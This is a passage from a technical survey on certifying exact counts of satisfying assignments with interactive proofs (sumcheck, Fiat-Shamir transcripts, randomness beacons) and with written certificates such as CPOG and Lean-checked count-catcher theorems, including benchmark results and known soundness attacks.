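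Couillard and colleagues implemented the prover as a BDD library called blic, writing about 900 lines of C++ for the library and 400 for the protocol. They tested it on quantified Boolean formulas, in which "for all" or "there is" applies to every variable. Each quantifier is an AND or OR of two copies of a formula, so the verifier obtains a claim about each copy and merges the two claims into one.

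The main test set contained 172 formulas, all false, from a 2022 solver competition. With a time limit of ten minutes and no preprocessing, the results were:

| Solver | Formulas solved | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| CAQE | 98 | none |
| blic | 96 | interactive |
| PGBDDQ | 91 | written proof |
| DepQBF | 87 | written proof |

Certification had a 2.8-fold overhead over computing the BDDs, and the soundness error never exceeded about 1.3 in a billion. The comparison favored blic in some respects. It left out a competition track with many variables, where BDD solvers do badly without further optimization. DepQBF solved 104 formulas when it didn't have to produce proofs. A preprocessor alone solved 97 of the formulas. Of the rest, CAQE solved 50 and blic solved 34.

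The advantage for the verifier was clearest on a second set of formulas, which encode a game of placing dominoes on a line. PGBDDQ also uses BDDs but writes out a conventional proof. These are the results for the true formulas at three sizes:

| Size | Data, blic | Data, PGBDDQ | Checking, blic | Checking, PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 20 | 11.6 MiB | 199 MiB | 0.07 s | 80 s |
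| 40 | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

For the false formula of size 40, checking took 0.99 seconds with blic and 5,464 seconds with PGBDDQ. Part of this gap is because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python and store proofs as text, so growth rates are a fairer comparison. Between sizes 20 and 40, blic's checking time rose about 14-fold and PGBDDQ's 64-fold. Interaction doesn't always save data, however. For two families in the main test set, which have many variables but very small BDDs, the exchange was no smaller than a written proof.

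None of these tests certified a large count. A formula whose variables are all quantified is either true or false, so its count can only be 1 or 0. The theorem covers counts of any size, but blic uses a fixed prime, 2^61 − 1, so it can only handle counts below about 2.3 × 10^18. The case for using CPCertify on large counts therefore rests on the theorem and on the overhead measured for yes-or-no questions.

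### A prover for the Davis–Putnam procedure

Most modern SAT solvers prove unsatisfiability by a form of resolution rather than with BDDs. They work on formulas in conjunctive normal form, an AND of clauses in which each clause is an OR of variables and negated variables. From the clauses "x OR A" and "NOT x OR B", resolution derives "A OR B", since x can't be both true and false. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated resolution can derive the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

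The Davis–Putnam procedure, from the 1960s, applies this rule to one variable at a time. For each variable x, it resolves every clause that contains x with every clause that contains NOT x, then deletes both groups. The protocol of Czerner and colleagues is competitive with a simplified version of the procedure. The verifier works backwards through the sequence of formulas, from the last one, which has no variables, to the original. It never reads the formulas in between, which may be exponentially long.

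For this to work, every step of the procedure must correspond to an operation on polynomials, and the verifier must be able to perform that operation when only x is left open. The protocol gives each clause a polynomial that is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, and adds these up. An assignment satisfies the formula if the sum is 0. The obvious encoding, 1 − x for x and x for NOT x, does not meet the verifier's requirement. Suppose the clauses with x contribute a(1 − x), those with NOT x contribute bx, and the others contribute c. The sum is then (b − a)x + a + c. Resolution should turn this into ab + c, but the verifier cannot compute ab + c from the coefficients b − a and a + c alone.

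The solution is to use x³ for NOT x. The sum is now bx³ − ax + (a + c), so the verifier can get b, a and c from the coefficients and calculate ab + c. For the contradiction x AND (NOT x), the polynomial is x³ − x + 1, so a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and the result is 1. A cube works better than a square because resolution can produce a clause with two copies of x, which give the factor (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x². Removing the duplicate means replacing x² with x, which would be wrong if x² also stood for NOT x.

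The protocol ends with the number of copies of the empty clause, and any nonzero value proves that the formula has no solutions (K = 0). This number doesn't measure how many solutions a satisfiable formula has, because eliminating a variable preserves whether a solution exists but not the number of solutions. For example, x OR y has three solutions, but eliminating x deletes its only clause and leaves two, y = 0 and y = 1.

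The program icdp, which implements the protocol, solved 79 of 108 unsatisfiable formulas within 20 minutes each, including some with more than 50 variables. The verifier took at most 0.2 milliseconds. But kissat, a modern solver, was about 100,000 times as fast as icdp's prover, mainly because icdp uses the Davis–Putnam procedure, which is much slower than current methods. Kissat's proofs were also quick to check at this scale, taking at most 347 milliseconds.

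### ResCertify

The next step was ResCertify, a protocol for resolution proofs found by any algorithm, which Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) present in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*. A resolution proof is a numbered list of clauses that begins with the clauses of the formula and ends with the empty clause. Each clause in between follows from two earlier ones. ResCertify encodes the list as three polynomials. One gives the clause at each line number, and the other two give the line numbers of the clauses it follows from. The verifier turns the conditions for a correct proof into polynomials that must be zero everywhere and tests them at random points, much as in CPCertify.

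The circuit determines every polynomial in CPCertify, so each question has only one right answer, whereas the prover in ResCertify chooses these three polynomials itself. A dishonest prover could therefore tailor its answers to the questions without having a fixed proof. To prevent this, ResCertify needs either a second prover that cannot communicate with the first, or a single prover that the verifier trusts to answer certain questions as if from a fixed table, regardless of earlier questions. A separate test checks that the answers come from functions close to multilinear polynomials.

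The implementation omits that test and trusts the solver to produce an object of the right form, but not to produce a correct proof. Czerner and colleagues argue that this can be reasonable if the solver's source code is public. Even with the test, the verifier can't detect whether two provers are secretly communicating or whether one prover remembers earlier questions. ResCertify can therefore protect users from errors in a solver but not from a malicious operator, whereas Sumcheck and CPCertify don't require trust in the solver or its operator.

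In exchange, the verifier's time grows linearly with the length of the formula and only logarithmically with the length of the proof. The tests used 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables, and all but 16 finished within an hour. For the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times as fast as tracecheck, a conventional proof checker, and received about a thousandth of the data. The prover took about 150 times as long as the solver picosat needed to find the proof, so after a one-minute search, proving would take two and a half hours. Neither picosat nor tracecheck is state of the art, and the protocol doesn't cover DRAT, the proof format that most modern solvers produce.

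Like the Davis–Putnam protocol, ResCertify can only prove that K = 0, but it could be adapted to certify a small positive count. To prove that K = 5, for example, the prover lists five accepting inputs, which the verifier checks by running the circuit. The verifier then adds five clauses to the formula, each excluding one of these inputs, and the prover shows that the result is unsatisfiable. This requires one clause for every accepting input, so it is impractical when K is in the billions.

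### Compiled counting circuits

Many programs that count large formulas work by knowledge compilation, which rewrites a formula as a circuit that makes counting easy. In the usual form, called d-DNNF, NOT gates apply only to inputs, the inputs of an AND gate never share variables, and the inputs of an OR gate are never both 1. Majority has this form:

((NOT x1) AND x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND (x2 OR ((NOT x2) AND x3)))

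BDDs are a special case, but d-DNNF circuits can be much smaller.

A prover can evaluate the multilinear extension in a single pass over such a circuit. The inputs of an AND gate share no variables, so their product never contains a square. The inputs of an OR gate are never both 1, so a + b can replace a + b − ab. At (10, 7, 5), the circuit above gives (1 − 10)·7·5 + 10·(7 + (1 − 7)·5) = −545, the same value as before.

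With f as the multilinear extension, the ith message of a sumcheck is

g_i(X) = 2^(n−i)·f(r1, …, r(i−1), X, 1/2, …, 1/2)

because setting a variable to 1/2 averages over its two values. For majority, the first message is 4·f(X, 1/2, 1/2) = 2X + 1, as in the original run. Each message is linear, so two passes determine it. With 100 variables and a compiled circuit of a million gates, all the messages together take about 200 million gate evaluations, which a processor can do in seconds.

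The final check is a problem because the verifier needs the value of f at a random point, where the original formula's polynomial usually has a different value. The verifier could evaluate the compiled circuit instead, if the circuit is small enough to read, but then it could also compute the count from that circuit without a prover. Both methods would count the inputs that the compiled circuit accepts, so if a compiler bug had lost some solutions, every check would still pass.

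The verifier still needs a proof that the compiled circuit and the formula accept the same inputs. It can quickly check, for each clause, that every input the compiled circuit accepts satisfies that clause. Proving that the circuit hasn't lost any solutions can be as hard as proving unsatisfiability. For example, if the formula compiles to the constant 0, proving that no solutions are missing means proving that K = 0. CPCertify solves this problem for BDDs by checking every gate of the original circuit. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) solves it for compiled circuits with a separate written proof.

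## Can the exchange be turned into a file that anyone can check later?

The verifier can save every message and challenge from a successful run. Someone who opens the file later can repeat all the checks but can't tell whether the prover knew the challenges in advance. If it did, the file is not evidence for the count, because anyone who knows the challenges can write a transcript that passes the checks for any claimed count without doing any counting.

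In the earlier example of majority modulo 101 with challenges 10, 7 and 5, a forger evaluates the majority polynomial at (10, 7, 5), gets 61, and works backwards. The last message can be the constant polynomial 61. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 122, which is 21 modulo 101, so the second message can be the constant polynomial 21. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 42, so the first message must equal 42 at X = 10, and its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the false count, say 5. The polynomial 52X + 27 meets both conditions.

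Even for a circuit with 100 inputs, this forgery takes only one evaluation of the circuit's polynomial. A saved transcript is therefore evidence only to the person who chose the challenges and to anyone who trusts that person.

### Replacing the challenges with hashes

The verifier sends only random field elements, so a hash function can generate them instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string of bits that looks random, and even a small change to the text gives an unrelated string. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced this use of hash functions in 1986 to turn identification schemes into digital signatures.

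Choudhuri, Hubáček and colleagues (2019), in *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir*, wrote out the Fiat-Shamir version of sumcheck. In round i, the prover computes its message g_i as usual. It then hashes the field, the claimed count, the circuit's polynomial and the exchange so far, including g_i, and uses the result as the challenge r_i. The file contains only the prover's n messages. A reader recomputes the challenges and runs the verifier's usual checks.

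The forgery above no longer works. The forger chose 52X + 27 to fit the challenge 10, but the challenge is now the hash of a text that includes 52X + 27, so it will almost certainly not be 10.

An honest prover makes no random choices, so two organisations that prove the same count with the same settings get identical files. Choudhuri and colleagues show that finding a second valid file for a true count is as hard as finding any valid file for a false count, at least when the hash behaves like a random function.

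### What the hash has to cover

If the hash leaves out something that affects the checks, the prover can choose that part after it knows the challenge.

For example, a prover can shorten its messages by omitting the constant coefficient, which the verifier can work out from the current claim. Suppose the hash also omits the claimed count. A prover for majority modulo 101 chooses 87 as the coefficient of X, hashes it, and gets a challenge of, say, 10. It then sets the constant coefficient to 60 and claims a count of 5. Its message is now 87X + 60, the same false message that worked for a prover that could predict the challenge, and it can complete the file with honest messages.

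Leaving the circuit out of the hash is also dangerous, because the prover could write its messages first and then search for a circuit that fits the last check. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) describes a similar attack on a different protocol, where the prover picks its messages, computes the challenge, and then solves for a false statement that passes.

A draft specification for a research group on internet cryptography calls the Fiat-Shamir transform "notoriously easy to get wrong". The hash starts with an identifier for the protocol and the application, so that nobody can reuse a proof in a different setting. The statement being proved comes next, followed by the messages in order. The draft also advises programmers to hash each message in the same function call that reads it from the file, so that they can't forget one.

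Even experienced teams make omissions of this type. According to Rekt News' *Default Settings*, Himanshu Sheoran and Valter Wik disclosed them in six independent proof systems between late 2025 and early 2026. One of the six was Jolt, where Dao and colleagues tested their faster provers.

### Retrying until a challenge is lucky

In the interactive protocol, the prover gets one challenge for each message. When the challenges come from a hash, the prover can compute a challenge in private and change the message if the result is unfavorable.

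Suppose a prover working modulo 101 claims that majority has a count of 5. It has 100 false first messages that each equal the honest one, 2X + 1, at one point. For example, 3X + 1 equals it at 0, and X + 2 equals it at 1. In the interactive protocol, the prover has to send one message before it sees the challenge, and the chance that the challenge is the point where that message equals the honest one is 1 in 101. If the challenge is instead a hash of the message, the prover can try all 100, and the probability that at least one works is about 63%.

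A prover with unlimited computing power can always find a lucky message in this way, so soundness holds only against provers with limited power. Cryptographers call such a system an argument instead of a proof. Choudhuri and colleagues prove that if the hash behaves like a random function, a prover that computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most Qd/p. For d = 20 and p = 2^61 − 1, a forger would therefore need about p/d = 1.15 × 10^17 attempts on average.

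That isn't enough protection, because a forger doesn't have to count anything. For the 40-variable formula, it can send arbitrary false messages that pass the sum checks in the first 39 rounds and retry only in the last one. The honest message in that round is the formula's polynomial with 39 variables fixed, and finding it takes only 21 evaluations. The forger constructs a false message that equals the honest one at 20 points, hashes it, and repeats this with new false messages until the challenge is one of those points. A thousand computers that each compute a billion hashes per second would succeed in about 32 hours. An honest prover using the direct method needs 1.8 × 10^16 field operations, so forging a proof takes only about six times as many steps as producing a real one.

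Running the protocol twice only doubles the forger's work, although it squares the error in the interactive version. Even if a single hash supplies the challenges for both runs, the forger can find a lucky challenge for the first run in round 39 and one for the second run in round 40.

A larger field does help, raising the expected number of attempts to 8.5 × 10^36 when p = 2^127 − 1. Kim analyses an extension field with p^4 elements, where p is a 31-bit prime. Drawing the challenges from that field gives about 10^36 expected attempts, but the count being certified is still known only modulo p.

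For the 40-variable formula, the file holds the prover's 840 field elements, which take up 13.4 kB with the 127-bit prime. The GKR proof for a circuit with 40 inputs and 50 layers of 200 gates grows from 87 kB to about 174 kB, and the reader also needs the circuit to check it.

### How far to trust the hash

The bound Qd/p assumes a random oracle, a truly random function that everyone can access only through queries. A real hash function is a short public program, so a proof in the random oracle model is only evidence that the real system is secure.

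Choudhuri and colleagues showed that a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, could be used either to count satisfying assignments or to forge these sumcheck files. Their construction splits a count into exponentially many short steps, and the saved state after each step includes a short proof that the work so far is correct. In principle, one computer could stop in the middle of a long count and hand it over to another that doesn't trust it.

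They also adapted a theorem by Canetti and colleagues that needs no random oracle. It uses a specially built family of hash functions and certain forms of sumcheck. The transform is then sound if no efficient attack on certain schemes for computing on encrypted data does much better than guessing the key. Later work has proved the transform secure for other specific protocols under standard assumptions. However, Arnon and Yogev say in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025) that such constructions are often inefficient and have limited practical use. Nearly all deployed systems use an ordinary hash function, on the assumption that it is good enough.

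In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail. They found a way to prove false statements in a widely used type of proof system based on GKR, whichever hash function the system uses. The attack relies on a maliciously designed circuit that computes the hash function. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) called this "a glaring security issue" for blockchains. As Fenzi notes in *How to prove more false statements* (2026), earlier counterexamples used protocols that researchers had designed to fail, but the protocol attacked here was a natural one. The paper also studies similar limitations for R1CS, a common way of writing a computation as a system of equations.

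For an exact count, the risk depends mainly on who chooses the circuit. The prover can't plant a hash function in a circuit that someone else chose. If the prover supplies the circuit, inspecting it may not be enough, because the prover could disguise what it computes.

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested accepting only circuits that are too simple to compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical for systems that handle large general computations, but it may be realistic for counting. SHAKE128, one of the hash functions in Orrù and Yun's draft, repeatedly scrambles a block of 1,600 bits. Each scrambling takes 24 rounds with one AND operation per bit, or 38,400 ANDs in total, so a circuit of 10,000 gates could not compute it with the standard design. But Arnon and Yogev also doubt whether such a restriction would make the system secure.

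In Arnon and Yogev's own repair, the prover has to solve a puzzle derived from the exchange so far before each challenge, and the challenge is a hash of the exchange and the solution. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the whole circuit can do, so the circuit can't compute the challenge. The verifier only has to check the solution in the file, which takes little work. Arnon and Yogev prove this secure in a model where the circuit can also query the random oracle, but only for protocols with three messages. They leave longer protocols, such as sumcheck, for future work.

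The machine-checked proofs mostly do not address this question. Kim's bounds apply only to the interactive protocol. Kim also reports that a Lean project for Longfellow, another proof system, proves soundness results for a model of its non-interactive verifier, but takes the circuit as trusted.

### Challenges from a public source

A randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number at fixed times, can replace the hash function. The prover posts its first message with a public timestamp, waits for the beacon's next number, uses it as the challenge, and then posts its second message. Anyone can later confirm that each message came before its challenge.

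This restores the interactive bound, nd/p, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The 61-bit prime is then enough again for the 40-variable formula, with an error of at most 3.5 in 10^16. But the beacon's operator must not reveal numbers early or choose them to suit the prover. Everyone must also agree in advance which series of posts counts, because otherwise the prover could start thousands and show only a lucky one.

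The waiting time depends on the number of rounds, because each round needs a new random number. At one number per minute, the 40-variable formula would take 40 minutes, and the GKR example, with 2,840 rounds, would take about two days. If one number were used for the whole run, the prover would know the later challenges before choosing its later messages.

### A proof in one message

A proof can do without a hash or a beacon if it is allowed to be much longer. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) describes proofs of counts in which the prover sends a single message and each reader then tosses a few coins to check it. The prover can't adapt to the coins because the proof is already finished, and every reader can toss new ones. The proof's length and the checking time are both 2^(n/2), up to factors polynomial in n and the size of the formula.

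A polynomial Q uses a single variable to represent half of the original variables. Each setting of the first n/2 bits is assigned a number j, starting from 0, and Q(j) is the number of accepting inputs that begin with that setting. These values sum to K.

For majority, the number j can stand for the first two bits. The settings 00, 01, 10 and 11 have 0, 1, 1 and 2 accepting inputs, and modulo 101 the prover sends

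Q(x) = 34x³ + 49x² + 19x

which has these values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. To test Q, the reader picks a random x, say 10, where Q(10) = 3. The reader also needs polynomials for the two bits themselves. The first bit of j is 0, 0, 1, 1 for j = 0 to 3, and the cubic polynomial through these values equals 7 at x = 10. The second bit is 0, 1, 0, 1, and its polynomial equals 97. The reader puts x1 = 7 and x2 = 97 into the majority polynomial and adds the results for x3 = 0 and x3 = 1, which are 73 and 31. The total is 104, or 3, as it should be. The reader then adds Q(0) to Q(3) and gets K = 4.

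A false Q would probably fail the test, since two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points. At the random x, the reader sums over only the second half of the variables, so the sum has 2^(n/2) terms.

For the 40-variable formula, the reader's sum has about a million terms and takes roughly 840 million multiplications. The formula's polynomial can have degree 400 in the first 20 variables together, and each of those variables becomes a polynomial of degree up to 2^20 − 1, so the degree of Q can reach about 420 million. With the 61-bit prime, the file takes about 3.4 GB, and a wrong file passes a test at one point with probability at most 1.8 in 10^10. The reader can lower this probability by testing more points.

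Shorter proofs take longer to check. If Q covers only the first 10 variables, the file shrinks to 1.6 MB, but the reader's sum has 2^30 terms and takes about 14 minutes at a billion multiplications per second. Williams also shows that more rounds can reduce both length and checking time. With c rounds, both fall to about 2^(n/(c+1)), and with n rounds the method is much like ordinary sumcheck.

The theorem covers all Boolean formulas, and circuits whose depth grows more slowly than n. In deeper circuits, the degree of the polynomial can get too large.

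Even these proofs need some randomness. To rule out every false Q with certainty, the reader would have to test more points than the degree of Q. In the example, that means 420 million points with a million terms each, about 400 times as many terms as an exhaustive count.

### Secret circuits

In all these methods, the reader needs the circuit for the final check. A polynomial commitment lets a company prove a count for a circuit that it keeps secret. The company first publishes a short string, the commitment, that fixes a polynomial without revealing it. For the final check, the company states the polynomial's value at a random point and adds a proof that the committed polynomial has that value there. In Orrù and Yun's version for sumcheck, the commitment is part of the statement, so the hash has to cover it too.

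Committing to the circuit's outputs is the most direct approach, but it requires processing a table of 2^n values. It also doesn't prove that the values came from the circuit. For example, a table with one entry of 5 and zeros everywhere else adds up to 5, although no circuit in this report's sense can output 5.

GKR is a better option because its verifier uses the circuit only to evaluate the wiring polynomials, and the prover can commit to those instead. A layer of 200 gates has a wiring table with 2^24 entries, about 17 million, but only 200 of them are nonzero, so the amount of computation in the commitment scheme should depend on the number of nonzero entries. The prover also has to show that the committed tables describe real gates.

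According to Thaler, the prover in modern short proofs does most of its work committing to data and proving that the data is well-formed. But for a count, the prover commits to one copy of the circuit and sums over 2^n copies. For 10,000 gates and n = 40, the commitment should add little to the prover's total work.

The extra assumptions matter more. A prover with enough computing power could open a commitment to a false value, so even the interactive protocol becomes an argument. KZG, a widely used commitment scheme, relies on elliptic-curve assumptions that a large quantum computer could break. It also needs a setup that generates a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge openings. Schemes that use only hash functions avoid both problems but have larger openings.

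A commitment alone doesn't keep the circuit secret, because the prover's messages also contain information about it. For majority, the first message is 2X + 1, which equals 1 at X = 0 and 3 at X = 1. These are the numbers of accepting inputs that begin with 0 and with 1, respectively. To hide this information, the prover can mix in a random polynomial that it committed to at the start.

The reader also can't tell what the secret circuit does. A company could commit to a circuit that rejects every input and correctly prove that K = 0. The reader therefore needs separate evidence that the committed circuit describes the system in question.

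## How does this compare with a written proof of a count?

A written certificate is a file that a program checks step by step. The check needs no random challenges or hash function, and a correct checker never accepts a false count. The drawback is that some certificates are many gigabytes long. The main formats build on the circuits that exact counting programs produce.

### Counting with a compiled circuit

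The exact counter d4 sets a variable to 0 and then to 1, simplifies the formula each time, and splits what is left into parts that share no variables, which it counts separately. It reuses the result for any part it has already counted. Some counters output only the final number, but d4 can also save its whole search as a circuit.

Take this formula with four variables and five clauses:

1. (NOT x1) OR x3 OR (NOT x4)
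2. (NOT x1) OR (NOT x3) OR x4
3. x3 OR (NOT x4)
4. x1 OR (NOT x3) OR x4
5. (NOT x1) OR (NOT x2)

If x1 = 0, the remaining clauses say that x3 = x4. If x1 = 1, clause 5 forces x2 to be 0, and the other clauses again say that x3 = x4. The saved circuit therefore uses gate C twice:

| Gate | Definition | Share of inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | (NOT x3) AND (NOT x4) | 1/4 |
| B | x3 AND x4 | 1/4 |
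| C | A OR B | 1/2 |
| D | (NOT x1) AND C | 1/4 |
| E | x1 AND (NOT x2) AND C | 1/8 |
| F | D OR E | 3/8 |

As in any d-DNNF, the inputs of an AND gate have no variables in common, and the inputs of an OR gate are never both 1. The fraction of assignments on which a gate outputs 1 is therefore the product of its inputs' fractions for an AND gate and their sum for an OR gate. Gate F outputs 1 on 3/8 of the 16 assignments, so K = 6.

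This circuit is a decision-DNNF, a d-DNNF in which the two inputs of every OR gate require opposite values of one variable. That variable is x3 for gate C and x1 for gate F, so anyone can see that the two inputs of each gate are never both 1.

### What a CPOG certificate has to prove

The calculation gives the circuit's count, which equals the formula's count only if the compiler made no mistake. Randal Bryant and three colleagues designed CPOG (certified partitioned-operation graphs) to prove that the compiler had made no mistake. Their paper, *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, uses the formula above as its example.

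The certificate has to rule out three kinds of error. If the compiler had lost gate E, the circuit would reject solutions such as 1000 and give a count of 4, so the certificate proves that the formula implies the circuit. If the compiler had left NOT x2 out of gate E, the circuit would also accept 1100, which violates clause 5, and the count would be 8. The certificate therefore also proves that the circuit implies the formula. The third error is a circuit whose structure can make the counting method give the wrong count. For example, adding the shares for x1 OR x2 gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, but the correct share is 3/4. The sum is too high because both inputs can be 1 at once.

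Proving that the formula implies the circuit is the hard part. The proof is a list of new clauses, each with a hint that names the earlier clauses it follows from. For each one, the checker assumes the clause is false and derives a contradiction. In the example, the first new clause is "x1 OR x3 OR A", so the checker assumes that x1, x3 and A are all 0. Clause 3 then forces x4 to be 0. But A is 1 by definition when x3 and x4 are both 0, which contradicts the assumption that A is 0. Eleven more such steps lead to the clause "F", which means every solution of the formula makes the circuit output 1.

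Gate C appears in both branches, so this proof establishes the same facts about it twice. In a large circuit, such repetition can make the proof exponentially longer than the circuit. CPOG avoids this by proving a lemma once for each shared gate. In tests on 50 formulas, lemmas made the proofs about eight times shorter at the median.

The other direction needs no written proof. A checker can verify that the circuit implies clause 5, (NOT x1) OR (NOT x2), by going through the gates once. An AND gate implies a clause if at least one of its inputs does, and an OR gate implies it if both do. Gate D has the input NOT x1 and gate E has the input NOT x2, so both imply the clause, and therefore F does too.

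DRAT, the usual proof format for SAT solvers, is not strict enough for counts, because it allows steps that remove solutions as long as a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. Over three variables, for example, "x1 OR x3" has six solutions. DRAT allows adding the clause "x2 OR (NOT x3)", which leaves four. Bryant and colleagues found that this let the checker for CD4, an earlier certifying version of d4, accept a wrong circuit. Their own format needed a similar repair when they discovered, while verifying their checker in Lean, that the hints for OR gates must not cite the formula's clauses.

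d4 finished 123 of 180 formulas from a 2022 model counting competition within 4,000 seconds each, and the CPOG tools fully verified 111 of those. At the median, producing and checking the proof took 12.5 times as long as running d4. For seven more formulas, the tools could prove only that the circuit implies the formula, so the circuit's count is a certified lower bound on K.

### Counts as theorems

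CPOG's own checker outputs a number for a formula in a file. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) turns the certificate into a Lean theorem stating that a particular formula has exactly K solutions. If the user also proves that the solutions correspond one to one to some mathematical objects, the result is a theorem about the number of those objects.

Their largest example is the number of Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids in which every row and column contains each of eight symbols once. There are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 of them. The proof uses symmetry to reduce the problem to grids with a fixed first row and column, then splits these into 737 cases. The certificates take up 7.9 TB. Counting with d4 took about 10 hours of computing time, generating the proofs 135 hours, and checking them in Lean 90 hours.

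A count proved as a theorem can serve as a lemma in a larger proof. For example, Fichte and Szeider prove that there are 12,172 triangle-free graphs on ten points, counting graphs that differ only in their labels as one. Their proof combines 42 certified counts using Burnside's lemma, which gives the number as an average over all relabellings. Another theorem uses a count of 1 to show that a particular graph is the only one of its kind.

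On the 180 competition formulas, count-catcher produced 96 theorems. Of the other 84, the counter d4 ran out of time on 57, and the proof generator ran out of time or memory on 26. Lean, which checks the certificates, timed out on one of 126.9 GB and rejected none. Giving the generator more time raised the number of theorems to 104. The three checks took about a quarter as long as CPOG's verified checker, partly because count-catcher tests 63 clauses at once when it checks that the circuit implies the formula.

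### Errors in the checkers

Fichte and Szeider also tested CPOG's two existing checkers on 91 certificates. The faster one, an unverified C program, reported a wrong count for seven of them. For one formula it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. These differ by less than one part in ten trillion, so random sampling would have no realistic chance of revealing the error. The certificates were valid, but the program's arithmetic sometimes discarded a remainder. Changing one line fixed it.

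The verified checker gave the right count every time, but its proof of correctness depended on two unproved lemmas in a library. Fichte and Szeider removed this dependency without changing the program that runs.

The theorems in count-catcher also rest on some unverified software. Lean's kernel is too slow to check these certificates directly. It took 24 seconds to check the number of domino tilings of a 4 × 4 board, compared with 16 milliseconds for compiled code, and it needed more than 64 GB of memory for a 6 × 6 board. count-catcher therefore runs its checks as compiled code and adds an axiom for each result. The theorem about Latin squares depends on 1,474 such axioms, so it is only as reliable as Lean's compiler and runtime.

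### Formulas that force long proofs

CPOG is one of several written proof systems for counts. The oldest is kcps, which Capelli (2019) introduced in *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems*. A kcps proof is a decision-DNNF in which every endpoint with output 0 is labeled with a clause of the formula that every input reaching that endpoint violates.

Fichte, Hecher and Roland's *Proofs for Propositional Model Counting* describes MICE, a proof system that does not use a circuit. Each line of a MICE proof gives the number of solutions to part of the formula when some variables have fixed values. The rules allow adding the counts of separate cases and multiplying the counts of independent parts.

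*The Relative Strength of #SAT Proof Systems* (Beyersdorff, Fichte and colleagues, 2024) shows that any kcps or MICE proof can be converted into a CPOG proof with at most polynomial growth. The same is not true between kcps and MICE, because each has short proofs for some formulas on which the other needs exponentially long ones.

Kcps and MICE proofs differ in size on a family of formulas about a triangle of points with n rows, where every point must hold either a black or a white pebble. A triangle with m points has 2^m solutions. A kcps proof needs at most 13m + 1 gates, but the length of every MICE proof grows exponentially with n.

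Other formulas are hard for both. The pigeonhole formula states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. It has no solutions, so the constant 0 is a correct circuit for it, yet both kcps and MICE need exponentially long proofs that K = 0. Capelli also found a family of formulas in which every clause is an OR of two variables without negations. Setting all variables to 1 satisfies these formulas, but every decision-DNNF for them is exponentially large. The current CPOG tools start from a decision-DNNF, so their certificates are exponentially large too. The CPOG format also allows more general circuits, to which this argument does not apply.

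*Circuits, Proofs and Propositional Model Counting* (Chede, Chew and Shukla, 2024) presents CLIP, the strongest system in this family, which can efficiently simulate the other three. The prover supplies a circuit that computes a running count, the number of accepting inputs up to and including a given one in numerical order. For majority, the running counts from 000 to 111 are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The prover also supplies a logical proof that the first value is right and that the count then rises by 1 exactly when the formula accepts the next input. The last value is then K.

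Chede and colleagues show why it would be difficult to find formulas without short CLIP proofs. If the logical part uses extended Frege, a powerful proof system that can introduce abbreviations, finding such formulas would settle one of two long-standing open problems by showing either that extended Frege itself sometimes needs very long proofs, or that some problems a program could solve quickly by looking up exact counts have no polynomial-size circuits. This difficulty doesn't mean that short proofs always exist, which would make NP equal to coNP.

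### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Sumcheck keeps the messages and the verifier's work small for every formula. The formula for the Latin squares has 512 variables, one for each combination of cell and symbol, and with the usual clauses each variable appears 24 times. There are at most (8!)^8 such squares, which is less than 2^127 − 1, so a 127-bit prime is large enough. The prover would send about 205 kB instead of 7.9 TB, and the verifier would do fewer than 25,000 multiplications. But the direct prover would have to sum over 2^512 assignments, so in practice it could never produce those messages.

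| | Interactive proof | CPOG certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining error | At most nd/p for sumcheck, or 3.5 in 10^16 for the 40-variable formula | None if the checker is correct |
| Verifier's work | Fewer than 1,600 multiplications for the 40-variable formula | Reads the whole certificate; 90 hours for the Latin squares |
| Size of evidence | Less than 7 kB for the 40-variable formula | Up to 33.9 GB for a competition formula that became a theorem; exponential for some formulas |
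| Prover's overhead | Sumcheck sums over all 2^n inputs; CPCertify takes time proportional to a BDD solver's | Proving and checking take 12.5 times the compiler's time at the median |
| What the user must trust | The verifier program and its random numbers, plus the hash function if the proof is a file | The checker, and the compiler and runtime that run it |
| Use as a lemma | No | Yes, as a Lean theorem |

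The first row matters little in practice, because a 3.5 in 10^16 chance of error is negligible compared with the risk of a software bug. CPOG's method has no random error, but its unverified checker was wrong on 7 of 91 certificates. Programs that verify interactive proofs have bugs too, as the omitted hash inputs in six proof systems showed.

The last row is a difference in principle, because a false count has a small chance of passing every check in a sumcheck protocol. A proof assistant can confirm that a transcript passes, but this doesn't prove that the count is correct. A larger calculation can still rely on several interactive results. If it uses 737 counts, and each would pass with probability at most 3.5 in 10^16 if it were false, then the chance that any false count passes is at most 2.6 in 10^13, which makes the total very reliable but doesn't prove it.

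A written certificate is the better choice when a compiler can handle the formula and the reader can store and process a large file. It also suits a count that many people will rely on for years, since nobody has to trust old random numbers or a hash function. Converting a circuit to a formula adds a variable for each gate, which gives the compiler a larger problem.

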